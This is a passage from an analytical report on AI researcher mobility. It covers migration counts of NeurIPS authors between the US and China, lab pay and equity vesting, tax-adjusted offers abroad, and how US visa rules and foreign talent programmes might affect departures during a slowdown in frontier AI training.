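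The 30-to-1 ratio also depends on a small number of people. About 1,830 of the traced Chinese-origin authors work outside China, not all of them in the United States, so the ratio implies at most about 60 US-origin authors in China. The method counts Chinese citizens who went to an American college as Americans, so some of those 60 may well be Chinese citizens who returned home after college. A few dozen more such people in the sample would have lowered the ratio sharply, even if the number of established researchers leaving US jobs had stayed the same.

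### Staying in China and returning to it

The Economist analyzed more than 4,000 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. Half had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, as City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* also reports. Among those with Chinese first degrees, the share who stayed in China to continue their studies and research rose from 30% to 68%. The share of those who went abroad and later returned rose from 12% to 28%.

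The return rate among Chinese-origin authors who had gone abroad more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, which is the strongest evidence in these counts that people are going back. But the share who had gone abroad fell by more than half. In 2019, 70 of every 100 Chinese-origin authors had gone abroad, and about eight of them had come back. In 2025, 32 of every 100 had gone abroad, and about nine had come back. Returnees therefore made up only a slightly larger share of all Chinese-origin authors in 2025 than in 2019.

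By these figures, nearly all of the increase in the share working in China came from more researchers staying there. In 2019, 30 of every 100 stayed and eight returned, for a total of 38, close to the 37% that Sheehan and Zhuang give for that year. By 2025 the total was 77, and it would have reached 72 even if the return rate had stayed at 12%. The 77 is well above the 69% that Ma and Yang found, which suggests that the two analyses sampled or classified people differently, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain.

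The 28% return rate includes people who had gone abroad to any country and people who returned as soon as they finished a degree, so it also isn't the share of Chinese-origin researchers in US jobs who have left them. In the smaller study, the ten in 100 who went to China were already publishing from US institutions at the start.

Fewer people are leaving China. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that about 20% of its engineering graduates now apply to US doctoral programmes, compared with about 50% before the pandemic, according to Segye Ilbo's *연구 지휘권·제조 공급망까지… 해외 인재 끌어당기는 中*. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*.

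Much of that drop seems to be recent. Rogelberg writes that the decline accelerated by 80% in the past year. If she means that arrivals fell 80% in one year, they were still at about 55% of their 2017 level the year before. A drop that sudden might partly reflect people who had moved but hadn't yet updated their records.

The Index also found that more researchers were still entering the United States than leaving it. Arrivals were at about 11% of their 2017 level, so the number leaving must have been less than about 11% of the number who arrived in 2017.

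### Signs that departures are rising

The most direct evidence of a recent increase comes from recruiters. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that three AI headhunters, working in China and San Francisco, had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before. Segye Ilbo states that these were the headhunters' own placements. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026), a Greek report of the same count, presents the earlier figure as the total number of scientists who returned that year, which is almost certainly wrong.

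Thirty is a minimum, because it leaves out people who used other recruiters, applied directly or went back to found a company. Even so, it is no higher than the older departure rate of 1.8% a year would predict. About 35% of researchers at US AI institutions are Chinese, according to The Economist's figures in VnEconomy, which would mean about 3,000 of the US-based authors at NeurIPS 2025. At the older rate, around 55 of them would go to China each year.

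The increase from fewer than ten to 30 is more informative than the total because the same three headhunters reported both figures. But the increase may only reflect growth in their business as Chinese companies began paying recruiters to search abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang published their study in December 2025, before the headhunters' year ended, so the 2.3% rate would not reflect any acceleration in departures in early 2026.

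More than 90% of Chinese nationals who earned US science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. By 2023 that share had fallen to about 83%, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI). At a constant rate, a 17% loss over five years is about 3.7% a year, compared with about 2% when 90% stayed.

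The doctoral rate is higher than the 2.3% for AI researchers, but the two are hard to compare. The doctoral rate covers every branch of science and engineering, and people are especially likely to move in the months after they finish a degree. Someone who has spent three years at a lab has passed that point, so the doctoral rate is probably a better guide to the labs' newest recruits than to their senior staff.

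Returns have also grown in other sciences. The same SCCEI brief describes a study of authors in elite chemistry, physics and life science journals, which found that 31 scientists of Chinese descent moved to China from abroad in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. The study doesn't cover AI. Given this growth, keeping 87 of 100 AI researchers looks like a good result for the United States.

The counts so far mostly cover researchers from China. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a brief from the European think tank Interface, covers more nationalities, using career profiles of 1.6 million technical AI professionals. It found that the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. It also found that, for the first time in years, more AI professionals moved from the United States to Europe than the other way.

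The 6% is probably a share of people who changed jobs, since 6% of everyone employed would be an enormous number. Most of the 1.6 million are software developers, data specialists or others who would never train a frontier model, and the dataset leaves out China's domestic workforce. Interface's figures suggest that departures are rising among AI staff in general, but they don't provide a rate for frontier researchers.

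### The researchers missing from the counts

A researcher who leaves Stanford for OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the next NeurIPS sample while still working in California, which makes the US share look smaller. The top employer of NeurIPS authors was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, and some of that change may come from Google publishing less.

Ma and Yang accept that their sample has too many academics and too few people from industry. According to Hindustan Times, they say this affects the direction of their result for Europe but not for the United States and China. They are probably right about the trend, since China's share rose by more than 13 points. The ranking is less certain, because if the sample's shares are applied to all 25,677 authors, China leads by only about 1,650 people, and the five leading US labs may together employ at least that many frontier researchers.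 Some of those researchers do publish at NeurIPS, and Chinese labs also have staff who don't publish, but a full count could plausibly put the United States back ahead of China.

Digital Science, a research data company, uses a broader definition, however, and counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The company also reports that 47% of China's top AI researchers are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries (VnEconomy).

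NeurIPS also has nearly three times as many authors as in 2022, so they are a less select group, and part of China's rise may come from researchers who would not have got into a smaller conference. The older figures are uncertain by a few percentage points. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give the United States 42% and China 28%, while Ma and Yang give 46% and 27%.

Ma and Yang didn't trace 60% of authors. They could follow only people with detailed profiles, and nobody knows whether those people move more or less than the others. Researchers also enter their own details, so someone who moved from California to Shanghai without updating their profile would still count as working in California.

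The labs' staff also differ from conference authors in where they come from. The Economist found, according to 凤凰网, that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That is less than half the Chinese share among researchers at US institutions generally. The share was 50% on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence team. The same departure rate among Chinese-origin researchers would therefore affect OpenAI much less than Meta.

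Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, which avoids some of these problems because a researcher who joins a lab and stops publishing stays in the study. But they chose their 100 people in 2019, so anyone who entered the field after ChatGPT came out in 2022 is missing. Studies that start from the destination overrepresent people who moved there. The Hoover Institution found that most of DeepSeek's US-trained authors went home, but a sample built around a Chinese company will include many returnees.

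The labs could answer much of this question from their personnel records, which show who resigned and often where they went next. Even a yearly total of departures by destination country would be better evidence than any of these studies.

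## What would employers elsewhere pay, and how much does pay decide?

Personnel records would show who left, but not whether they left for a better offer. Recruiters for Chinese companies now claim to match Silicon Valley pay. Checking that claim requires calculating total compensation, because salary is a small part of what a US lab pays its researchers.

### What a package contains

A top package combines a salary, equity, and sometimes a bonus. Equity comes as options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, or as restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares at no cost. Both vest over time, meaning employees earn them in stages and lose whatever hasn't vested if they leave.

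Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* calculates that the company spent about $322,000 per employee in a single quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. The rest comes to roughly $460,000 a year in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. The average covers all 5,300 staff, so researchers probably get more. It also excludes restricted stock units, because Anthropic only begins to record their cost in the quarter of the listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

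The equity is worth far more than the salaries. At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic's outstanding options and RSUs came to nearly $44 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. Few employees hold close to that much. The options' average purchase price is $2.91, so Anthropic must have granted most of them by about mid-2025, when it was still setting prices around $2.38, and more than four-fifths of the staff have joined since the end of 2024. RSUs alone average about $16 million per employee, which is a better guide to what a recent hire might hold, though executives and early staff still inflate that average.

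How much of this a leaver loses depends on the vesting schedule. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a quarter of the options held by the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, vested after his first year and the rest vest monthly over the next three, which is a common pattern. Someone on that schedule who resigns after 11 months gets nothing, but would keep a quarter by waiting one more month.

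### When staff can sell

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its shares opened at $111.50 but closed at $88.30 the next day (MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026)). A lock-up agreement restricts sales by most existing holders for at most 180 days, to mid-May 2027, and by the co-founders for up to a year (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). After these early chances to sell, most staff must fix the amount, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days (Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*).

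Vesting ties researchers to their jobs but lock-ups don't, although people often call both "golden handcuffs". The lock-up also covers former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so it gives a researcher no reason to stay or to leave. Researchers keep their vested shares even if they move from San Francisco to Beijing.

OpenAI hasn't listed its shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks the company will be ready to list in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*).

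OpenAI's staff can sell their shares when the company arranges a sale. According to *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026), current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares in the latest sale, at a company valuation of $852 billion. It also reports sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in November 2024. OpenAI bought the latest batch with its own money, while outside investors bought the earlier ones. If a slowdown scared off investors and OpenAI needed to save cash, these sales could stop, leaving its researchers with shares they couldn't sell. Google, Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX, are already listed, so their staff don't have this problem.

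### What employers elsewhere pay

The table gives the most useful figures from 2025 and 2026. "Disclosed" figures come from company accounts, though reporters did the division for some of them.

| Place | Figure | Basis | Typical or exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | About $1.3m a year in personnel costs per Anthropic employee, before RSUs | Disclosed | Average for all staff |
| US | Nearly $44m in options and RSUs per Anthropic employee, at $83 a share | Disclosed | Average, raised by early staff |
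| US | $100m packages that Meta offered in 2025 | Reported | Exceptional |
| China | 10m yuan ($1.39m) a year or more | Claimed by recruiters | Typical for core staff at ByteDance's Seed unit, DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| China | 20m yuan ($2.78m) a year | Claimed by recruiters | Exceptional |
| Britain and the EU | No good public figure for frontier researchers | – | – |
| Gulf | No good public figure for frontier researchers | – | – |

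The yuan figures, which include cash and equity, come from the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Specialists with only three to five years' experience get the 10 million. Recruiters also told Tech Planet that a senior DeepSeek researcher would now find anything below 20 million uncompetitive, so that figure isn't a firm ceiling, though some headlines present it as the top of the market.

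Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing who recruits from Meta, Google and Anthropic, told Mint that some of his clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed those in Silicon Valley. According to the same article, US companies generally still pay much more. Both statements could be accurate if a few Chinese employers match US pay for a few people. Sun's claim is also about salaries, and a Chinese company could pay several times an American salary without coming near the value of the equity. Headhunters earn their living from such moves, so they have a reason to make the offers sound good.

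Segye Ilbo reports a more careful claim from headhunters in China and San Francisco, that Chinese offers are sometimes worth more than Silicon Valley ones after tax and living costs. The headhunters gave no figures, but public tax rates and rents are enough to check whether the claim is plausible.

### Matching a San Francisco package

A single researcher on an H-1B visa at a San Francisco lab might have a salary of $500,000 and $8 million in unvested RSUs, about half the Anthropic average. If the RSUs vest evenly over four years, total pay is $2.5 million a year. Federal, state and payroll taxes take about 51%, leaving $1.22 million, or $1.14 million after rent of $80,000.

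Because good pay figures are lacking for London, Paris and Abu Dhabi, the table estimates what an employer in each city would have to pay for the researcher to end up with the same $1.14 million. The last column repeats the calculation with the lab's share price cut in half. The rents are assumptions and the taxes are approximate.

| City | Main tax treatment | Rent | Yearly pay needed | If the lab's shares halve |
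|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (current job) | US federal tax up to 37%, California tax up to 13.3% | $80,000 | $2.5m | $1.5m |
| Beijing | Up to 45% | $40,000 | $2.1m | $1.3m |
| Shenzhen | About 15% for people who qualify for a refund | $40,000 | $1.4m | $0.9m |
| London | Up to 45%, plus 2% national insurance | $80,000 | $2.3m | $1.4m |
| Paris | Up to 45%, with 30% of pay exempt from income tax, plus surtax and social charges | $60,000 | $2.1m | $1.3m |
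| Abu Dhabi | No income tax | $60,000 | $1.2m | $0.7m |

The table already accounts for the forfeited equity, because the $2.5 million consists mostly of RSUs that the researcher would give up by leaving. Subtracting the $8 million as well would count that equity twice. A new employer could pay the difference over four years or offer a large payment at the start, as long as the total is the same. But equity in a private company abroad is worth less than its stated value if the researcher can't sell it.

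The special tax regimes make a big difference. Shenzhen belongs to a scheme for the region around Hong Kong that refunds most income tax above 15% to foreigners and some returnees. Returnees generally need a right of long-term residence abroad, so a Chinese citizen with a green card has a better chance of qualifying than one on an H-1B. France exempts part of the pay of people it recruits from abroad for up to eight years. Britain doesn't tax newcomers' foreign income and gains for four years, which could help someone selling shares in a former US employer, but it taxes their British salary in full.

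By this arithmetic, the headhunters' careful claim is plausible. After tax and rent, an offer of 20 million yuan in Beijing leaves about as much as $3.3 million a year in San Francisco. It would beat the package of anyone with the same salary as the researcher in the example and less than about $11 million in unvested equity. An offer of 10 million yuan is equivalent to $1.6 million on the same basis, and would be a large pay cut for that researcher unless the job was in Shenzhen and came with the tax refund.

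Someone with the average $16 million in RSUs would need 27 million yuan, well above both Chinese figures recruiters gave. So recruiters' best offers can beat the packages of recent hires, but probably not those of most who joined Anthropic before its valuation rose sharply. Few employers abroad are likely to match Meta's $100 million.

Living costs matter less to these researchers than to most people. A researcher who spends $200,000 a year and moves somewhere half as expensive saves $100,000, less than a tenth of what's left after tax and rent. Local subsidies also help only modestly. Mint reports that Shenzhen advertises more than $700,000 for qualified returnees, under a tenth of the $8 million in RSUs.

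US citizenship changes the Gulf figure most, because the United States taxes its citizens and green-card holders wherever they live. A US citizen would need about $1.8 million in Abu Dhabi instead of $1.2 million, and US tax would also offset much of the Shenzhen refund. Citizenship makes little difference in Beijing, London and Paris, where local taxes are high enough to offset most of the US tax bill.

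Giving up citizenship is expensive as well. Anyone worth at least $2 million who renounces usually has to pay tax as if they had sold everything they own the day before. Roughly the first $900,000 of gains is exempt. Long-term green-card holders face the same rule. Many lab researchers would pass the $2 million threshold on their vested shares alone. Of the three colleagues who leave for Beijing, the one on an H-1B would avoid both the "US persons" rule and this tax.

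### How a slowdown would change the sum

A slowdown could make it cheaper to hire a US lab's researchers. If the share price halved, the researcher in the example would earn $1.5 million a year. An employer in Beijing could match that with 9 million yuan, which is less than its core staff already get. An employer in Abu Dhabi would need to pay only about $740,000.

A fall in Anthropic's share price would affect employees differently depending on when they joined. Anthropic valued its shares at $17.66 at the end of 2025, according to its executive pay disclosures. Someone who received $1 million of RSUs at that price had $4.7 million at the listing price of $83, and would still have more than $2.3 million if the shares then halved. Someone who received $1 million of RSUs at $83 would be left with $500,000. The average option holder would profit even if the price fell by 95%.

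A fall in a lab's share price would weaken the financial incentive to stay, mainly for recent hires, who are also less likely to have families and houses in California. The lab could respond by giving them more shares, as technology companies often do after a slump, though this costs existing shareholders money.

It's uncertain how far Anthropic's shares would fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as tying its success to having its models automate AI research, with a warning that it would otherwise lose to rivals. On that reading, a pause by Anthropic alone would hurt its share price more than one that bound all the labs, because rivals would overtake it. But even a shared slowdown would leave Anthropic with about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal.

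Investors didn't seem very worried in November. A week after the midterm elections had made a slowdown more likely, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and then sold the shares above it. OpenAI's case is less clear. It cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hisse.net's *ChatGPT'nin sahibi OpenAI halka arz için tarih verdi!*, but nothing in the report links the cut to safety or regulation.

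Shares keep vesting while a researcher stays employed, whatever happens to their price. When Anthropic moved staff from pretraining to safety projects, they kept earning their equity unless the company changed their contracts. In a six-month slowdown, hardly anyone with millions still to vest would have a financial reason to leave. In a slowdown of three or four years, most of today's grants would vest, and researchers could leave with their shares. The labs would have to keep granting new equity to retain them, when the shares might be worth less.

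Foreign offers could also fall if they are high only because of competition from US labs, but in China that seems to be only part of the reason. According to ChinaTechNews, pay there jumped in late 2025 when a large Chinese technology company offered triple salaries to engineers at leading model startups, and the startups raised pay to keep them. Chinese employers would presumably still compete with one another during a US slowdown.

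### How strongly pay moves people

The best evidence on how top technical people respond to money comes from research on taxes. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) found that for each 1% increase in the share of income that "superstar" inventors keep after tax in a country, the number of foreign ones living there rose by about 1% and the number of native ones by about 0.03%.

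For example, if a country cut its top tax rate from 50% to 45%, high earners would keep 55 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, a 10% rise. By these estimates, the country would end up with about 10% more foreign top inventors, but only 0.3% more domestic ones.

In their 2015 working paper, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva explain that they reached these figures by using patent records from 1977 to 2000 to follow inventors across eight countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland). Simply comparing countries would be misleading, because a government that cuts taxes may also be making the country attractive in other ways. So they compared the top 1% of inventors, ranked by how often later patents cited theirs, with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. Both groups lived with the same schools, visas and economy,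 but only the top group was sure to pay the top tax rate.

The gap between natives and foreigners held up when the comparison group changed. Estimates ranged from 0.63 to 1 for foreigners and from 0.02 to 0.03 for natives. Kleven, Landais and Saez had found a similar gap among European footballers, with estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 for foreign players and 0.07 to 0.16 for domestic ones. Part of the gap arises because most natives already live at home, so even a large number of returning emigrants would barely raise the total.

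If there were 1,000 frontier researchers in the United States, 600 of them foreign, and take-home pay fell by 10% relative to other countries, this estimate implies that there would eventually be about 60 fewer foreigners and one fewer American. Some of the 60 would be people who never came. In the worked example, halving the lab's share price cuts take-home pay by 38%, and the same method would predict the loss of more than a third of the foreigners. That prediction is unreliable because it applies the estimate to a change in pay far larger than an ordinary change in tax rates would cause.

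Another reason for caution is that China isn't among the eight countries, and moving from San Jose to Shanghai is a bigger step than moving from Paris to Geneva. Inventors were also less sensitive to a country's tax rate when their company did much of its research there, as is true for most frontier researchers in California. On the other hand, a slowdown would change the work itself, which a tax rise doesn't do.

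The main survey evidence suggests that the work matters a great deal. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, contacted 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 completed the survey. They asked which factors were important in considering a move to another country, and people could choose as many as they liked:

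| Factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations in the destination | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to immigrate | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

Pay wasn't a separate option. Some people presumably counted it under professional opportunities, along with colleagues, interesting problems and enough compute to work on them, so the survey doesn't show how much of the 91% is about money. The percentages also show how many people care about each factor, not how much. A researcher who ticked all six might still choose where to move mainly to be near an ageing parent.

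The survey may also overstate how readily people move. Among respondents with a first degree from China, 53% gave themselves more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years. If those estimates were accurate, at least 13% of the group would have moved in that time. The researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied moved to China at a rate of only about 5% per three years. The comparison is imperfect because the survey includes people who lived outside the United States and counts moves for study, but the gap is large.

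Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite a survey of people with AI doctorates from US universities who had chosen to leave the country. Of these, 58% said job opportunities abroad were highly relevant to their decision, and 57% said the same of family and friends abroad. A halt to frontier training would make jobs abroad more attractive even if no foreign employer raised its pay. Family would still give some researchers a reason to leave and others, such as those with children in Californian schools, a reason to stay.

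## How do visa rules push researchers out of the US or draw them elsewhere?

In the survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, only 24% of machine-learning researchers counted immigration difficulties in their current country as a factor in moving. A slowdown could raise that share, especially if labs lay people off, because a foreign researcher on a work visa can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them.

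### When the project stops

If a slowdown ended the training run an H-1B researcher was working on, their visa would be unaffected because it depends on the job rather than the project. The lab couldn't put them on unpaid leave, since federal rules require employers to keep paying H-1B workers even when they have no work for them. Moving from pretraining to safety research in the same office would usually need no new petition, though a very different job or a move to another city might.

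If a lab dismisses researchers on H-1B visas, they have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, switch to another visa or leave. They can generally start a new job as soon as the immigration agency, USCIS, receives the new employer's petition, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. Those already selected in the annual H-1B lottery don't have to enter it again. The 60 days usually start after the last day of pay, so a lab could give researchers more time with a long paid notice period.

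The 60-day grace period covers people who resign as well as those who lose their jobs. But someone with 25 days left on their authorised stay gets only 25 days, and USCIS can shorten the period or refuse it altogether, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating The 60-Day Grace Period For Foreign Workers Whose Employment* (2026).

In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period that certain foreign workers, including H-1B holders, have after losing a job. A dismissed worker would be in the country unlawfully from the next day, along with any family members on dependent visas. Comments closed on 10 November, and El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S. would have to* (2026) reports that DHS had not yet issued a final rule. DHS argues that a person's status should last only as long as the job it depends on, and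 that employers could offer the vacancies to Americans (Prothom Alo's *Trump administration proposes ending 60-day H-1B visa grace period after job loss*). *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), submitted on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the grace period makes a single job loss less likely to push talent out of the country.

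The 60-day grace period matters to researchers who lose their jobs without warning, since those who line up a new employer before resigning wouldn't need it. If only one lab paused, 60 days should be plenty because its rivals would be hiring. But if all the leading labs cut staff in the same month, their researchers would all be looking for sponsors at once. Banks and robotics companies can also sponsor H-1Bs, so the deadline might lead some researchers to leave frontier AI but stay in the United States.

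Layoffs could also hurt the foreign staff who remain. Caldwell (2026) reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* that on 18 September President Trump ordered officials to consider an employer's "recent or planned layoffs" of US workers when deciding H-1B petitions, including those already filed. A lab that laid off American engineers during a slowdown might struggle to renew its foreign researchers' visas.

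Recent graduates with science degrees from US universities can usually work for up to three years on their student visas, and are allowed 90 to 150 days of unemployment in that time. DHS tried to cap most student stays at four years, but a federal judge threw out that rule on 16 November (Business Standard's *US student visa rule struck down* (2026)). These graduates still need an H-1B or another status before their three years run out.

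### The green-card queue

A researcher with a green card no longer depends on a sponsor. The United States issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and people born in any one country can normally get only about 7% of them. Unused green cards can go to people further back in the queue, but demand from people born in China and India far exceeds the limit.

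Green card applicants wait in the queue for their country of birth, even if they have changed nationality. A Canadian citizen born in Wuhan waits with other people born in China. If they are married to someone born in France, they can use the much shorter queue for French-born applicants.

Each category also has its own queue. EB-1 is for people of extraordinary ability, outstanding researchers and some managers. EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. At the start of 2026, EB-1 places were going to people born in China and India who had applied about three years earlier. People at the front of the EB-2 queue had waited more than four years if they were born in China and more than 12 if they were born in India. New applicants may wait longer, since these figures describe only the people now at the front.

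Many frontier researchers have a good case for an EB-1 green card. Applicants without a major international prize must meet at least three of ten criteria, which include influential work, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay, so researchers can qualify even if their lab keeps their best work secret. People of extraordinary ability can apply without an employer, and losing a job doesn't cancel their place in the queue. But a researcher from India with an approved EB-1 petition still needs a temporary visa to stay in the US until the queue reaches them.

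The O-1, a temporary visa for extraordinary ability, has similar criteria but no annual cap or lottery. Applicants still need a US sponsor, and DHS wants to end the grace period for O-1 holders too.

These queues push some scientists out. Kahn and MacGarvie (2020), in *The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs*, used the fact that the delays affected only some nationalities to estimate their effect. They found that the share of Chinese graduates of US doctoral programmes who stayed in the US fell by 2.4 percentage points for each year of delay. Among Indian graduates who faced delays of at least five and a half years, the share was 8.9 points lower.

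At that rate, the United States would lose about seven of every 100 Chinese graduates if they faced a three-year wait. The effect on a lab's senior staff is probably smaller, because the study covered new PhDs in all sciences. But it took place in normal times, so it may understate how many people in the queue would leave during a long halt to frontier training.

### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought from abroad, compared with usual fees of a few thousand dollars. The order exempts people already in the country who extend their stay or change status (Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026)). The order would therefore rarely affect an H-1B holder who moved from one San Francisco company to another.

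The courts disagree about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is lawful. A federal court in Washington upheld it, but in June 2026 a Massachusetts judge ruled that it was a tax the president had no power to impose, according to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Appeals Ruling Striking Down $100,000 H-1B Fee Requirement* (2026). An appeals court refused in July to suspend the Massachusetts ruling (Financial Express' *Relief for H-1B applicants*). In September, Trump extended the fee for another year. Twelve days later, a second judge, in California, blocked federal agencies from implementing it because they had skipped the required rule-making process (The Korea Times' *Second judge blocks Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas* (2026)).

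After that ruling, employers no longer had to pay the fee, but USCIS has warned that it intends to collect it if the courts lift the block, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). An employer who hires from abroad now could still have to pay it later.

The $100,000 H-1B visa fee seems to have had a large effect while it lasted, though most of the figures come from the White House. Employers paid it for just over 700 petitions in its first year. Requests to bring in workers through US consulates fell by nearly 97% between the 2025 and 2027 lottery seasons, and lottery registrations by the largest outsourcing firms fell from 24,946 to 2,055 (Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026)).

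Another change makes these figures hard to interpret. For the 2027 season, the government also replaced the random lottery with one that favours better-paid jobs, and total registrations dropped by nearly 40%, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). Nobody has separated the effects of the two changes.

The White House also points out that the share of registrants with at least a US master's degree rose from 45.1% to 66.1%. But if total registrations fell by 40% over the same year, the number of registrants with such degrees fell by about 12%, and their share rose because the number without them fell by more than 60%.

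A leading lab can easily afford the $100,000 H-1B fee, which is 4% of the $2.5 million a year earned by the researcher in the pay example. The fee is much harder on the employers that might hire researchers in a slowdown. Smaller technology firms, startups and nonprofits found it prohibitive, according to TechTarget's *U.S. court block of H-1B visa fee adds to uncertainty* (2026).

DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a second fee, of $103,265, for every petition that counts towards the annual limit of 85,000. It would cover people already in the United States, such as new graduates. It would also apply to postdocs who move from a university to a company, because universities can hire outside the limit and companies can't. H-1B holders who have already been through the lottery could still change companies without the fee.

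The Labor Department also wants to raise the minimum pay for sponsored workers. Under its March proposal, the minimum for the most senior level would rise from the 67th to the 88th percentile of local pay for the occupation, and the final version was under review in November (Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026)). The leading labs already pay far more than that, but a startup that offers a modest salary and a lot of equity might not qualify, because shares generally don't count towards the minimum.

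These rules could do more damage together. If DHS abolished the grace period and the courts restored the $100,000 fee, a dismissed researcher might have to leave the US at once and apply for a new visa at a consulate. An American startup that wanted to hire them could then owe the fee, even if they had left only a month earlier.

### What other countries offer

The table shows the main terms of the programmes abroad as governments had published them by the end of 2025. Some fees and thresholds may have changed since. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

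| Programme | Who qualifies | Job offer needed | Decision time | Government fees | Family | Permanent stay | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: K visa | Young science and technology graduates | No | – | – | Unclear | No direct path | – |
| Britain: Global Talent | People endorsed by an approved body, or winners of major prizes | No | Up to 8 weeks for endorsement, then about 3 for the visa | £766, plus £1,035 a year for health care | Partner can work | 3 years for most researchers | A few thousand a year |
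| EU: Blue Card | Graduates and experienced IT staff above a salary threshold | Yes | Up to 90 days | Varies by country | Partner can work | 5 years; about 2 in Germany | About 89,000 in 2023 |
| Netherlands: highly skilled migrant | Staff of approved employers above a salary threshold | Yes | About 2 weeks | About €400 | Partner can work | 5 years | – |
| Canada: H-1B holders' permit (2023) | H-1B holders living in the US | No | – | About C$255 | Partner could work | Through other schemes | 10,000 applications, then closed |
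| Canada: Global Talent Stream | Specialists and listed technology jobs | Yes | About 2 weeks | About C$1,155, mostly paid by the employer | Partner can usually work | Through other schemes | – |
| UAE: golden visa | Scientists, well-paid specialists, investors and others | Depends on category | Days to weeks | Roughly $1,000 | Included | Renewable 10-year visa | 158,000 in Dubai in 2023, all categories |
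| Singapore: ONE Pass | People earning S$30,000 a month, or with outstanding achievements | Not always | About 4 weeks | About S$330 | Partner can work | Separate application | About 4,200 in the first year |
| Hong Kong: Top Talent Pass | People earning HK$2.5m a year, or graduates of leading universities | No | About 4 weeks | Up to HK$1,900 | Partner can work | 7 years | Over 90,000 in about two years |
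| South Korea: Top-Tier visa | Highly paid specialists with elite degrees and experience | Yes | – | – | Included | 3 years | – |
| Japan: J-Skip | People earning ¥20m with a master's degree or 10 years' experience | Yes | A few weeks | Small | Partner can work | 1 year | – |

The numbers aren't comparable. The Dubai figure includes property investors and people who already lived there, and well over 90% of successful Hong Kong applicants have come from mainland China. The Blue Card total covers every kind of skilled job, and Germany issued more than three-quarters of the cards.

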